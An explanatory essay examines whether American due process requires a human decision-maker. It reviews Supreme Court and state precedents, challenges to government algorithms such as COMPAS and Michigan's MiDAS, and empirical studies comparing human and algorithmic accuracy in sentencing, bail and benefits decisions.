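# Does Due Process Imply a Right to a Human Decision-Maker?

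## What is a right to a human decision, and what does due process guarantee?

The United States Constitution guarantees due process, which means that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes a person's life, liberty or property. A right to a human decision would entitle someone to have a person judge their case, either before the decision takes effect or on review. The Constitution does not mention such a right, and for most of American history the question did not arise because only people could decide cases. Agencies now use software to sort welfare recipients and predict tax fraud, and a large language model, an AI system trained on text, can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. Government could now rely on machine decisions for much of its work, meaning decisions that take effect without a person judging the individual case. Lawyers disagree about whether due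 process permits this.

### Catherine Taylor's background check

The law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), introduces the problem with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. In Huq's retelling, an Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor loses federal housing assistance because she fails an automated background check, and the mistake is discovered only when "one conscientious human being" takes the trouble to look.

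Taylor sued the company that ran the check, and the facts found in the lawsuit are different. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas in *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker Inc* (2011), Taylor and her husband met a counselor at the Benton Public Housing Authority in April 2010 to complete a check for a housing voucher. The screening service returned five criminal entries, all for people with Taylor's date of birth. Two were for a Chantel Taylor, convicted of child abuse in Florida, because the search had treated "Chantel" as a possible alias for "Catherine". The other three were for a different Catherine Taylor, who had Illinois convictions for theft, forgery and drug possession and a tattoo on her left ankle. The counselor, Wanda Taylor (no relation), read the report with the couple in the room. She doubted the name Chantel, saw that the applicant had no tattoo, and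 approved the couple the same day. They never received a voucher, because Taylor had found work and the family's income no longer qualified.

The district judge dismissed her lawsuit, finding no evidence that the company's procedures were negligent. In *Taylor v. Tenant Tracker, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit affirmed the dismissal because a brief episode of frustration and unhappiness did not count as actual damages.

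The best-known example of a machine wrongly refusing someone is therefore an example of a human in the loop, a person who takes part in a machine-assisted decision before it takes effect. Wanda Taylor, the counselor, caught the error because she could look at the woman in front of her, and because the report included a warning that a search without fingerprints has limited effectiveness. Someone who favors human decisions can cite Taylor's role. A skeptic can answer that she needed better data, since the company's next report, produced the following afternoon with more identifying details, showed no criminal history. It would have been troubling if the housing authority's computer had turned the first report directly into a letter of refusal.

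### What the Due Process Clauses protect

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause binds the federal government, and the Fourteenth Amendment's binds the states and local bodies such as a housing authority. Neither clause applies to ordinary private employers. In a letter about data brokers, Consumer Reports (2011) recounts that a local Red Cross refused a job to an applicant named Taylor after a report from the broker ChoicePoint. An applicant in that position has to rely on statutes, even if the data is bad.

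Of the three interests the clauses name, life and liberty are plainly at stake in executions and imprisonment. The third, property, covers more than the word suggests. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City residents sued because officials had stopped, or were about to stop, their welfare payments. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing drug counseling, though he said he did not use drugs. The Court treated welfare as an entitlement of anyone who meets the statutory conditions, more like property than a gift, so officials could not end it without due process. *Goldberg* dealt with people already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a first-time applicant like Taylor has the same protection, though many lower courts have said yes.

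New York reviewed a recipient's eligibility in several steps before stopping payments. A caseworker with doubts had to discuss them with the recipient and then persuade a supervisor that the recipient was ineligible. The supervisor sent a letter giving reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing, with witnesses, only after that.

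The Court held that this was not enough. Before payments stop, the recipient must have:

- timely notice that details the reasons
- a hearing, with the chance to present evidence and argument orally and to confront adverse witnesses
- an impartial decision-maker, who took no part in the determination under review
- a statement of the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it, though not a full opinion

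The recipient may also bring a lawyer. The hearing had to come before benefits ended because a person on welfare has nothing else to live on. The Court reasoned that a wrongful termination could leave the recipient without the means to survive during the dispute, and make it harder to pursue.

In *Goldberg*, New York's procedure for ending welfare benefits was unconstitutional even though three officials could review a file before payments stopped. A human decision is therefore not sufficient for due process, but *Goldberg* leaves open whether it is necessary. Huq suggests that it is hard to make sense of a "hearing" without a natural person who listens or reads the written submissions. That has some force as a point about ordinary language, but the justices in 1970 were choosing between sets of human procedures and were not asked about any other kind.

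Not every loss requires all the procedures listed in *Goldberg*. The Court said there that the required procedure depends on how grievous the loss is and on the government's interest in acting quickly. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have used a balancing test to decide how much procedure is due.

### General rules and individual decisions

Due process gives people a hearing on decisions about them, but usually not on general rules that apply to everyone. Two Denver tax cases illustrate the distinction. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged landowners for paving a street and set each owner's share. The owners could file written objections, but the council approved the charges without holding a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the owners should have had a chance to support their objections with argument, however brief, and with proof if necessary.

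Seven years later, the Supreme Court decided *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A property owner objected that it had not been given a hearing first, and lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule affects more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice, and that they are protected by their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule. *Londoner* was different because it involved only a few people, each exceptionally affected on individual grounds.

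Software fits this division badly. Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that automated systems combine adjudication (deciding how the law applies to a particular person's case) with rulemaking, and keep the safeguards of neither. Programmers inevitably alter a rule when they translate it into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the change. In the search that matched "Chantel" to "Catherine", for example, somebody had to decide how loosely names should match, and that choice then applied to every applicant.

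Under the reasoning of the Denver cases, a housing authority could adopt such a matching rule without a hearing for each person it might affect. But when applying the rule produces a finding that a particular applicant is a convicted felon, that finding rests on individual grounds and is not a general rule, even though the same code screens everyone else. So if due process contains a right to a human decision, that right applies to adjudication.

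### Versions of the right

People who call for a human decision can mean different things. The table sets out four possible meanings, using a housing application like Taylor's as the example.

| Version | When a person judges the case | What happens to the application |
|---|---|---|
| A human decides first | From the start | An official weighs the records and decides; software at most finds the records |
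| A human in the loop | After the software's output, before the decision takes effect | An official checks the software's recommendation and can reject it |
| Human review on request | After a machine decision, if the applicant asks | The software refuses; an official with power to reverse looks again |
| A human judge in court only | After the agency has finished, if the applicant sues | Software handles both the application and the agency appeal |

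Some proposals combine these. An opt-out, for instance, lets software decide unless the applicant asks for a person beforehand. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A bill introduced in the U.S. House in 2019 would have let people request human review of certain automated decisions about them. Jury rights rest on separate constitutional text, chiefly the Sixth and Seventh Amendments, so a defendant may have a claim to human jurors regardless of what due process requires.

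If a human decides first or is in the loop, the agency pays for a person's time in every case and the applicant doesn't have to do anything. Review on request costs far less because most people will not ask for it, but some of those who don't ask will never have understood that the machine made a mistake. Review can also be slow. In *Goldberg*, New York's rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that the state did not keep to those limits. An agency can reduce the harm from delay by continuing payments until the review is over. The machine then in effect only proposes a termination, and a person who objects gets a human judgment before losing anything.

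Access to a human judge in court is the weakest of the four protections. Courts that review agencies commonly ask whether the evidence could support the agency's findings, rather than weighing the evidence themselves. An applicant could therefore have her case reviewed by a human judge without any human ever deciding whether she was eligible.

### Why timing matters

As Huq explains in detail, no decision is purely automated, because people are involved in every one. Designers choose the model's type and structure, and matching a model to a task takes judgment because each type has its own tendencies. Designers also select, clean and label the training data, which usually record what other people did. Arrest records, for example, reflect the assumptions of the officers who made the arrests. Other workers keep the system running. If any human contribution were enough to satisfy the right to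 a human decision, every machine decision would satisfy it, and the right would protect nobody.

Huq concludes that the right must require human judgment after the software has classified a particular person. The engineer who calibrated the system years earlier is, in Huq's phrase, "cold comfort". Huq compares this demand to the legal distinction between a rule and a standard. A speed limit is a rule, fixed before anyone drives, whereas a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and someone has to decide after an accident what it required. This still leaves open whether the later human judgment would be a fresh decision on the merits or only a check that the system ran properly.

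Huq considers several reasons why it might matter when people are involved: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons, and wider social effects. Huq argues that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision, and that people would be better off with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Denver cases offer at least part of a reply to Huq, because American law already treats the timing of a judgment as important. Choices made in advance for everybody are left to politics, while findings about one person call for a hearing. This distinction explains why someone must attend to the individual case at the time, but it does not yet show that the decision-maker must be human.

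### What has changed since 2020

Huq wrote about machine learning systems that use patterns in past cases to sort people into categories, such as defendants likely or unlikely to commit another crime. Large language models have made several of the article's technical assumptions outdated.

One assumption was that machine decisions were plausible only for high-volume questions with plenty of historical data and a measurable outcome to predict. This included bail, welfare and hiring, but excluded most of what happens at trials. A language model does not need past outcomes for each new task. An agency can give it the statute, the file and written instructions, and ask it to decide a question on which nobody has collected statistics.

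Huq also described automated decisions as seemingly closed to the reasons a person might offer. This was a fair description of a risk score, which takes a fixed set of inputs and cannot take account of an argument its designers did not foresee. But a language model can read a letter from an applicant who says she has no tattoo and has never lived in Illinois, compare it with the report, and write a reply that addresses her point.

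The third assumption is harder to assess. Huq saw no suggestion in the literature that machines could answer ethical questions, and so concluded that they could not decide hard legal cases. Language models now routinely produce reasoned answers to such questions, including whether a claimant had good cause for missing a deadline or whether a penalty is too harsh. That ability does not settle whether government should make their answers binding. This is a problem for Huq's position, which rejects a general right to a human decision and relies on machines' technical limits to determine what they should not decide. As machines overcome those limits, anyone who wants to reserve some decisions for people has to give a moral or legal reason.

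The argument about timing still holds for language models and is, if anything, stronger. People still build the models, and agencies still choose and instruct them. But the engineers who build a general-purpose model may never have thought about housing vouchers, so their earlier judgments have even less to do with any one applicant than those of the designers Huq had in mind.

Scholars still disagree about whether AI decisions are harder to understand than human ones. Huq doubted that machines are systematically harder to understand than people, whose minds are also closed to inspection. By contrast, *Position: AI's growing due process problem* (2025), a paper for a machine learning conference, argues that researchers cannot yet explain what causes an AI system's decisions, and that trade secret law keeps outsiders from using even the limited methods available. It concludes that government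 should not use AI in its current form for decisions subject to due process. A language model's ability to write reasons does not by itself answer that objection, because a well-written explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its result.

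## Do existing American precedents already require a human?

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a machine may decide a case in which due process applies, though it has ruled several times on which people may do so. One of those rulings, in a dispute over fees for selling livestock, says that "the one who decides must hear," which seems to answer the question directly.

### The Secretary of Agriculture and the Kansas City stockyards

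In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City Stock Yards. The statute required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony and an Acting Secretary listened to the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. The agencies brought fifty lawsuits, alleging that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence, the arguments or their briefs, and knew only what his employees had told him in private. A lower court struck out the allegation. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), because if it was true, the agencies had not received the hearing that the statute required.

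Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed the Secretary's assistants to investigate, subordinates to sift and analyze the evidence, and the parties to argue in writing. But the officer who made the findings had to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind them. Hughes called this a duty "akin to that of a judge" and "not an impersonal obligation".

Whether software can "hear" depends on which part of that description matters. A large language model can take in written evidence and argument, and Hughes did not require either to be spoken. It may also be more thorough than a cabinet officer facing a long record, which in this case ran to 1,340 printed pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits, by the end of the litigation. Hughes was also worried about one official hearing the case while another decided it, and a program that reads the whole file and then decides does not divide the work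 that way.

Hughes wrote that a hearing ensures that whoever decides is "bound in good conscience" to consider the evidence and be guided by it alone. Those words can fairly be read to exclude a program, which has no conscience, at least in the sense Hughes would have recognized. But he was addressing a different problem. He was rejecting the idea that Congress had given the power to the Department of Agriculture as a whole, so that one official could study the evidence and another could make the findings. He meant that a particular officer had to take responsibility, and in 1936 that officer could only be a person.

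*Morgan* also interprets a statute. The Court said it did not need to consider the constitutional requirement because the statute itself demanded a full hearing. When the case returned two years later, in 1938, the Court brought the two requirements closer together. It held the rate order void and explained that a "full hearing" includes the basic fairness that is "of the essence of due process" in proceedings like a trial. By then it was known that the Secretary had only sampled the testimony and had largely adopted findings his subordinates prepared. The main defect, however, was that those subordinates had prosecuted the case, and the agencies never had a chance to answer their proposals.

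The 1936 rule matters most when the law assigns a decision to an official who leaves it to software. Suppose a program drafts a denial of benefits and the official signs it without opening the file. The agencies accused the Secretary of nearly the same thing, with employees in place of the program. If the official reads the evidence as well as the draft, the program has only sifted and analyzed the evidence, which Hughes permitted. The rule therefore helps guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

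*Morgan* is less useful against an agency that openly assigns the whole decision to software. Hughes wrote that if the Assistant Secretary had heard the argument, found the facts and made the order, the case would have raised "simply the question of delegation", meaning whether the statute let the Secretary hand over the job. An agency might therefore avoid the problem in *Morgan* by removing the human altogether, if its statute allows this.

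### Why a handed-over decision is hard to prove

After losing in 1938, the government reopened the proceedings, and the Secretary issued a new order covering the disputed years. The trial court let the agencies depose the Secretary. He also testified at trial, where he was questioned at length about how much of the record he had studied, how he had consulted his subordinates and why he had disregarded a memorandum that favored the agencies. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order and added that the Secretary should never have faced these questions. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that questioning a judge in this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that courts owe the same respect to an official who does similar work.

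The first ruling gave the agencies a right to prove that the Secretary had not considered the evidence, but the second took away the most obvious means of proving it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court made an exception for a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. But someone who suspects that an official copied a program's conclusion will usually have little evidence except the decision itself, which will probably state that the official considered everything. The 1933 rate order also referred to "careful consideration of the entire record".

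Computer systems can produce evidence that did not exist in United States v. Morgan (1941), such as a log showing that an official approved forty denials in ten minutes. A claimant could argue that the log records only conduct, not mental processes. The agency could answer that Justice Frankfurter's opinion said the Secretary of Agriculture should not have been questioned about the "manner and extent" of his study of the record, and that a log is evidence of the same thing. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because reading a log does not require an official to testify, but Morgan does not settle the point.

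Frankfurter was protecting the independence of an official who had taken responsibility for a judgment. A fully automated decision has no such official, so claimants might be able to inspect it more freely than a person's decision, unless trade secret law stood in the way.

### Clerks, a coal miner and private insurers

The Supreme Court has been fairly relaxed about who may act as a decision-maker. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), a man arrested for impaired driving objected that a clerk of the municipal court had issued the warrant. Tampa's clerks were civil servants who took in traffic fines and prepared the court's dockets, and they did not need a law degree. The Court unanimously upheld the clerks' power to issue warrants. It held that anyone who issues a warrant must be neutral and detached, and must be capable of determining whether there is probable cause. The clerks worked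 for the judges and had no connection to the police, and the Court presumed that they could tell whether a sworn statement described drunkenness or trespass.

The *Shadwick* test favors supporters of machine decisions, because a court could run software that has no link to the police and measure how well it identifies probable cause. Justice Lewis Powell also wrote that the warrant requirement "does not turn on the labeling of the issuing party". But Powell assumed that the issuing party was a person. He defended the clerks' competence by pointing out that grand jurors and trial jurors, who are also laypeople, make harder judgments. He relied on a judge's supervision of the clerks, and he left open whether a state could give the power to someone outside the judicial branch. *Shadwick* also interpreted the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches and arrests. A warrant begins a criminal case,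 and a court still has to decide whether the person is guilty.

Four years later the Court considered the case of a lay judge who could send people to jail. C. B. Russell, a coal miner with no legal training, presided over the police court in Lynch, Kentucky. He refused Lonnie North the jury that Kentucky law guaranteed, convicted him of driving while intoxicated, and sentenced him to 30 days in jail. Kentucky's attorney general later conceded that the law did not allow a jail sentence for a first offense.

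In *North v. Russell* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that North's trial before a lay judge did not violate due process, because he could have had a new trial before a judge who was a lawyer, without identifying any mistake in the first. An appeal automatically canceled the conviction, and he could seek bail while he waited. A defendant who did not want a lay judge could plead guilty in the police court and go straight to trial before a lawyer-judge.

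*North* is the best precedent for letting a machine decide first and offering human review on request. It also suggests that the review would have to be generous, since Kentucky gave defendants a fresh trial, not just a check on whether the first judge had acted reasonably. The majority acknowledged that many defendants would have no lawyer, but assumed that police judges told defendants about this right and the 30-day deadline for using it. An agency that buried the offer of human review at the bottom of a letter could not rely on the same assumption.

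The Court left open whether a state may imprison someone whose only trial was before a lay judge, and some states do so. The ABA Journal's *Can a nonlawyer judge send you to jail?* cites a Sixth Amendment Center count of eight states where defendants can appeal to a lawyer-judge but have no right to a new trial. In those states, the appeal depends on the record from the lay judge's court.

Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *North*, thought that jailing someone after a trial before a judge like Russell was "constitutionally intolerable". He reasoned that a defendant's right to a lawyer presupposes a judge who can understand what the lawyer is talking about. This reasoning is hard to use against machines, since current language models know far more law than Russell did. Stewart and the majority were arguing about legal competence, and neither had to consider a decision-maker that was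 competent but not human.

Under Medicare Part B, which helps pay for doctors' services, the government let private insurers such as Blue Shield of California handle claims and choose who made the final decision. Part B received about 158 million claims in 1980. A patient could ask a second employee of the insurer to review a refusal and, if at least $100 was in dispute, could then have an oral hearing before an officer whom the insurer selected. The law provided no further appeal. William McClure received only part of the cost of an air ambulance because a hearing officer thought he could have gone to a closer hospital. He and two other patients sued, and a district court ruled that they should have hearings before administrative law judges, who work for the government.

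In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court. The justices presumed that the hearing officers were unbiased, and noted that federal money paid for both the claims and the officers' salaries. They also found that the patients had not shown that another level of review would reduce mistakes, and that due process did not require every hearing officer to be a lawyer.

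Under *McClure*, a claimant who wants a human decision-maker would probably have to produce evidence that a human makes fewer mistakes, because the Court refused to assume that better-qualified officers would. But the patients in *McClure* lost partly because the existing officers appeared qualified. Federal instructions called for "an attorney or other qualified individual" with a thorough knowledge of Medicare, and told officers to be particularly patient with older people. Of the nine officers whose backgrounds were in the record, two were retired administrative law judges and five had extensive experience in medicine or medical insurance. An agency defending software could offer test results in place of such qualifications. A court might accept them as evidence of competence, but it would be extending *McClure*, which concerned human officers.

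According to figures in the case, insurers changed their first decision, wholly or partly, in 51 to 57 percent of the claims they reviewed between 1975 and 1978. Hearing officers then changed 42 to 51 percent of the decisions that reached them. Patients had chosen to contest these claims, so the figures do not give the error rate for Part B as a whole. But they suggest that making a first decision final would be reckless, whether a person or a machine made it.

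### A grid that decides part of the case

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition, applied for Social Security disability benefits in 1979. An administrative law judge found that she could no longer work as a maid but could still do light work. The judge also had to decide whether enough suitable jobs existed. Before 1978, vocational experts answered that question at hearings, and critics complained that they treated similar claimants inconsistently. In 1978, the agency adopted a grid based on physical ability, age, education and work experience. When a claimant's characteristics matched a rule in the grid, the rule determined whether suitable work existed. Campbell was 52, with a limited education and a history of unskilled jobs, and under the grid she was not disabled.

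The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this method in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The number of jobs in the national economy is not unique to any claimant, so the agency could settle it once in a general rule rather than argue it repeatedly in a system that held more than a quarter of a million hearings a year. But the agency still had to determine each claimant's abilities from evidence at a hearing, where claimants could also try to show that the grid did not fit them. The Court thus applied much the same distinction as in the Denver tax cases, this time within a single claim.

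Heckler v. Campbell comes closer to approving a machine than any other Supreme Court ruling on decision-makers. After the judge classified Campbell, nobody exercised any judgment about whether she could find work. It is hard to see why it would matter constitutionally whether a judge or a computer looked up the answer in a printed table.

But a person had already decided everything that was particular to Campbell, including how much physical work she could do. The regulations also told judges not to apply the age categories "mechanically" in borderline cases. And the agency had published the grid, so a claimant's lawyer could read the relevant rule and argue against using it. A language model that weighed Campbell's medical evidence would be doing work that the Court expected to take place at the hearing. *Campbell* does not support using a model this way, but it does not forbid it, since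 the Court was interpreting the Social Security Act and asking whether the grid was arbitrary.

### Challenges to government algorithms

A more recent case seems to require a human more directly. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Loomis challenged a sentence that a judge had imposed after seeing a computer-generated risk score. The state claimed that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, he pleaded guilty to two charges, and the court dismissed the more serious ones but could still consider them at sentencing. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether someone will reoffend by comparing them with similar people. The judge cited his high scores along with other factors and refused probation. Loomis was sentenced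 to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a secret method, that group statistics had deprived him of an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took gender into account. The court ruled against him in an opinion reproduced on FindLaw, reasoning that "other independent factors" supported the sentence and that the scores had not been determinative. For future cases, it required presentence reports to warn judges about the tool's weaknesses and barred judges from treating a score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community.

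Huq concludes from this limit that a human judge must be in the loop, and that Wisconsin could not fully automate bail decisions. That is a reasonable inference about COMPAS, since a judge has to determine the result if a score cannot. But there are several reasons not to read *Loomis* as establishing a general right to a human decision. A human judge had sentenced Loomis, so the court did not have to consider what would happen without one. The limit is arguably obiter dictum, a remark that was not needed to decide the case and so does not bind later courts. The court was also responding to a particular weakness of COMPAS, its reliance on data about groups. A program that read Loomis's whole file and answered his arguments would raise a different question. Courts outside Wisconsin also do not have to follow the ruling.

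Even in Wisconsin, the limit may not change much. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, law professor Christopher Slobogin pointed out that, all else being equal, a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely. A judge can say that a score was only one factor without knowing whether the sentence would have been the same without it, and the 1941 *Morgan* ruling makes it difficult for anyone else to find out.

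People challenging algorithms have done better when they focused on secrecy and mistakes. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities sued after Idaho's health department used a statistical tool to cut their care budgets. *Position* reports that the developers discarded over half of the available data on past participants and built the tool from only 733 data points. The department estimated that the tool would give 15 percent of people an inadequate budget. It had never checked whether the tool was cutting budgets arbitrarily, and it claimed the tool's details were trade secrets.

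The court rejected the trade secret claim and found a violation of due process. The department's notices made it very difficult for participants to work out why their budgets had fallen, so they could not effectively challenge the cuts. Idaho had an appeals process, but people with developmental disabilities could not navigate it on their own, and 39 percent of them had no legal guardian to help. The right to appeal was not enough to make up for a system that nobody could understand. The ruling was based on bad notice, secrecy and error, and it did not establish that a person must set each budget.

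In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers also objected to a secret formula. The district had used a private company's software to rate them by their students' test results, and relied on the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. A federal judge rejected some of their claims but let their procedural due process claim go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge was concerned that the district could dismiss teachers over scores that neither they nor the district could verify. A principal who simply accepted the scores would not have solved that problem. The parties settled before the court made a final ruling on the claim.

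Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, also sees secrecy as the constitutional problem. In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that government cannot protect due process with a "black box" system because the person affected does not learn which factors it used. He cites the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched his image to surveillance footage. A court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software's design and database, but Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while he fought for that information.

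Garrett proposes that governments use "glass box" models, which show the factors and weights behind a prediction, and test them before relying on them. He says these models perform as well as opaque ones. *Position* is more skeptical of AI but takes a similar view of simple statistical scores, favoring extreme transparency over a ban. A published scoring formula could meet these demands without a human making the decision. A large language model currently could not, because it has no short list of factors and weights to disclose. If researchers learned to explain language models reliably, that would answer Garrett's objection, but not the objection that only a person may judge another person.

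## Do human decision-makers correct more errors than they add?

People who want a human decision-maker often expect more accurate decisions. A human reviewer can correct a machine's errors but can also reverse its good decisions, so the argument from accuracy depends on how often each happens.

### Facts the system never recorded

Software can use only the information in its records, while a person may notice more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts and express this difference in symbols. If a court wants to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, the machine's prediction is f(X), where X is recorded information such as age and past convictions. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts outside the data, such as remorse, and ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness. A judge can do better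 than the machine by using U, and worse by responding to ε or handling X inconsistently.

The counselor in Catherine Taylor's case used a U-type fact when she saw that Taylor had no tattoo. Huq accepts that people can know things about themselves that an agency doesn't. He adds that agencies may have financial reasons not to correct bad records.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked for such facts in 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. For each of 21 magistrates, they generated a large set of simple decision trees (short series of yes-or-no questions) that predicted the magistrate's rulings about equally well. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 percent of rulings contradicted every tree. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and found an explanation each time: the data contained a mistake,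 the defendant had charges in another county, or the magistrate had mentioned a detail that the dataset left out.

This is good evidence that magistrates use facts outside the data, but not that they use them well, because the researchers did not measure whether the unexplained rulings were right. Some of these facts were missing only because of poor record-keeping. A county could add charges from elsewhere to its database, and a language model could read the transcript of a hearing. The hardest facts to capture are those that nobody thinks to write down or mention.

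The same study also found that magistrates often decided similar cases differently. Decisions by the same magistrate matched 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. The decision a Harris County defendant receives therefore depends heavily on which magistrate is on duty.

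### How review can make a good system worse

Huq argues that human review may raise the total number of mistakes, and some arithmetic shows how. Suppose a machine refuses 10,000 applications and 5 percent of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who reverses 60 percent of the wrong refusals fixes 300 mistakes. If the reviewer also reverses 4 percent of the 9,500 correct refusals, that creates 380 new ones, and the agency is now less accurate than before. More generally, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and r the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

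c × e > r × (1 − e)

To reduce total errors when 5 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. When 50 percent are wrong, the reviewer only has to be more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a correct one. A reviewer who reduces errors in an inaccurate system could therefore add errors to an accurate one. The formula counts every mistake equally, although refusing food to a hungry family is worse than paying someone a little too much. Courts weigh such differences under the *Mathews* test.

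Supporters of review on request can answer that errors will be common among reviewed cases, because the people who ask for review will mostly be those whom the machine got wrong. Huq doubts this because he expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals. He imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the machine correctly refused, appealing alongside Catherines, whom it wrongly refused. The reviewer has no easy way to tell a true story from a false one. When an Elizabeth wins, she may receive a benefit that would otherwise have gone to someone who needs it, and when a dangerous defendant wins release, somebody may get hurt.

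This worry is reasonable, but it is weaker against some versions of the right than others. If many wronged people never appeal, an agency could help them appeal, or have a person check every refusal before it takes effect. The Medicare figures in *Schweiker v. McClure* suggest that reviewers can find a lot to correct, since insurers changed more than half of the decisions they reviewed. Some of those changes may have been mistakes, but probably not most of them.

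Huq also argues that review is pointless when the law has already fixed which facts matter. A driver cannot get out of a speeding ticket by explaining that the road was empty, but can still object that the radar measured a different car. Taylor's complaint was similar, since the criminal records were not hers.

Huq's last objection is that agencies should repair the system instead of correcting one case at a time. He worries that individual corrections keep a bad system going, and he would rather spend the money on audits and better data. But agencies often learn about faults from individual complaints, and Huq concedes that individual review may help diagnose wider problems.

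### Sentencing after *Booker*

Huq supports his argument with the history of federal sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines are a simple algorithm that combines the seriousness of the crime with the defendant's criminal record to produce a range of months in prison. Judges generally had to stay within that range until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, which let judges depart from the range much more freely.

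The economist and law professor Crystal Yang, whose work Huq cites, found that differences in sentencing between judges doubled. A defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six more months in prison. Yang also found that racial disparities grew, even after accounting for the crime and the defendant's characteristics, though not all researchers agree.

*Booker* is weaker evidence about accuracy than it first appears, because nobody knows the correct sentence for each defendant. If the guidelines were too harsh, judges who departed from them may have made sentences more just even while making them less consistent. Huq admits in a footnote that disparity alone does not prove that a system is flawed, because deciding which differences are unwarranted requires a theory of punishment. The racial disparities are much harder to excuse, since no respectable theory of punishment justifies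 them.

### When officers override a prediction

Studies of reoffending have a clearer measure of success, because researchers can check what people did later. In a 2018 study by Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent, which Huq cites, officers could change the risk level that a scoring tool assigned to an offender, and their changes made the predictions less accurate overall. A 2016 study of federal probation officers reached a similar result, and a 2005 review of research on sexual offenders found that statistical predictions were the most accurate available. Huq concludes from this evidence that human review seems generally to increase errors.

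The tools in this field are not very accurate. On one common measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review of pretrial tools found scores between 0.64 and 0.73. Researchers also usually count new arrests or convictions, which leave out crimes that police never discover. Even so, if the officers had noticed important facts outside the data, their changes should have improved such mediocre predictions.

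Research on bail is more mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared New York City judges with a machine learning model. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

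A comparison like this requires some guesswork, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The city assigned cases randomly to lenient and strict judges, so Kleinberg's team could use defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

A 2025 study by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found the opposite for the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that courts use. Its recommendations were wrong more often than judges' own decisions, and it recommended cash bail too often. Kleinberg's team had built an advanced model for research, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Huq's conclusion about human review is therefore too broad, because a person may make a strong model's decisions worse and still decide better than a weak model.

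### Michigan's false fraud accusations

The studies of overrides concern machines that were at least somewhat accurate, but Michigan's unemployment agency used a much worse one. In 2013 it launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) and let it decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 applicants and had an error rate of 93 percent.

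The 93 percent figure comes from a state review of about 22,000 fully automated findings. Robert Charette reported figures for a larger group in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The software alone had found fraud in 40,195 cases, and 85 percent of those findings were wrong. People had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 percent of those findings were wrong. The gap suggests that people helped, but it does not measure exactly what they contributed, because the two groups may have contained different types of cases. The figures also suggest that an agency can still have a very high error rate when people are involved.

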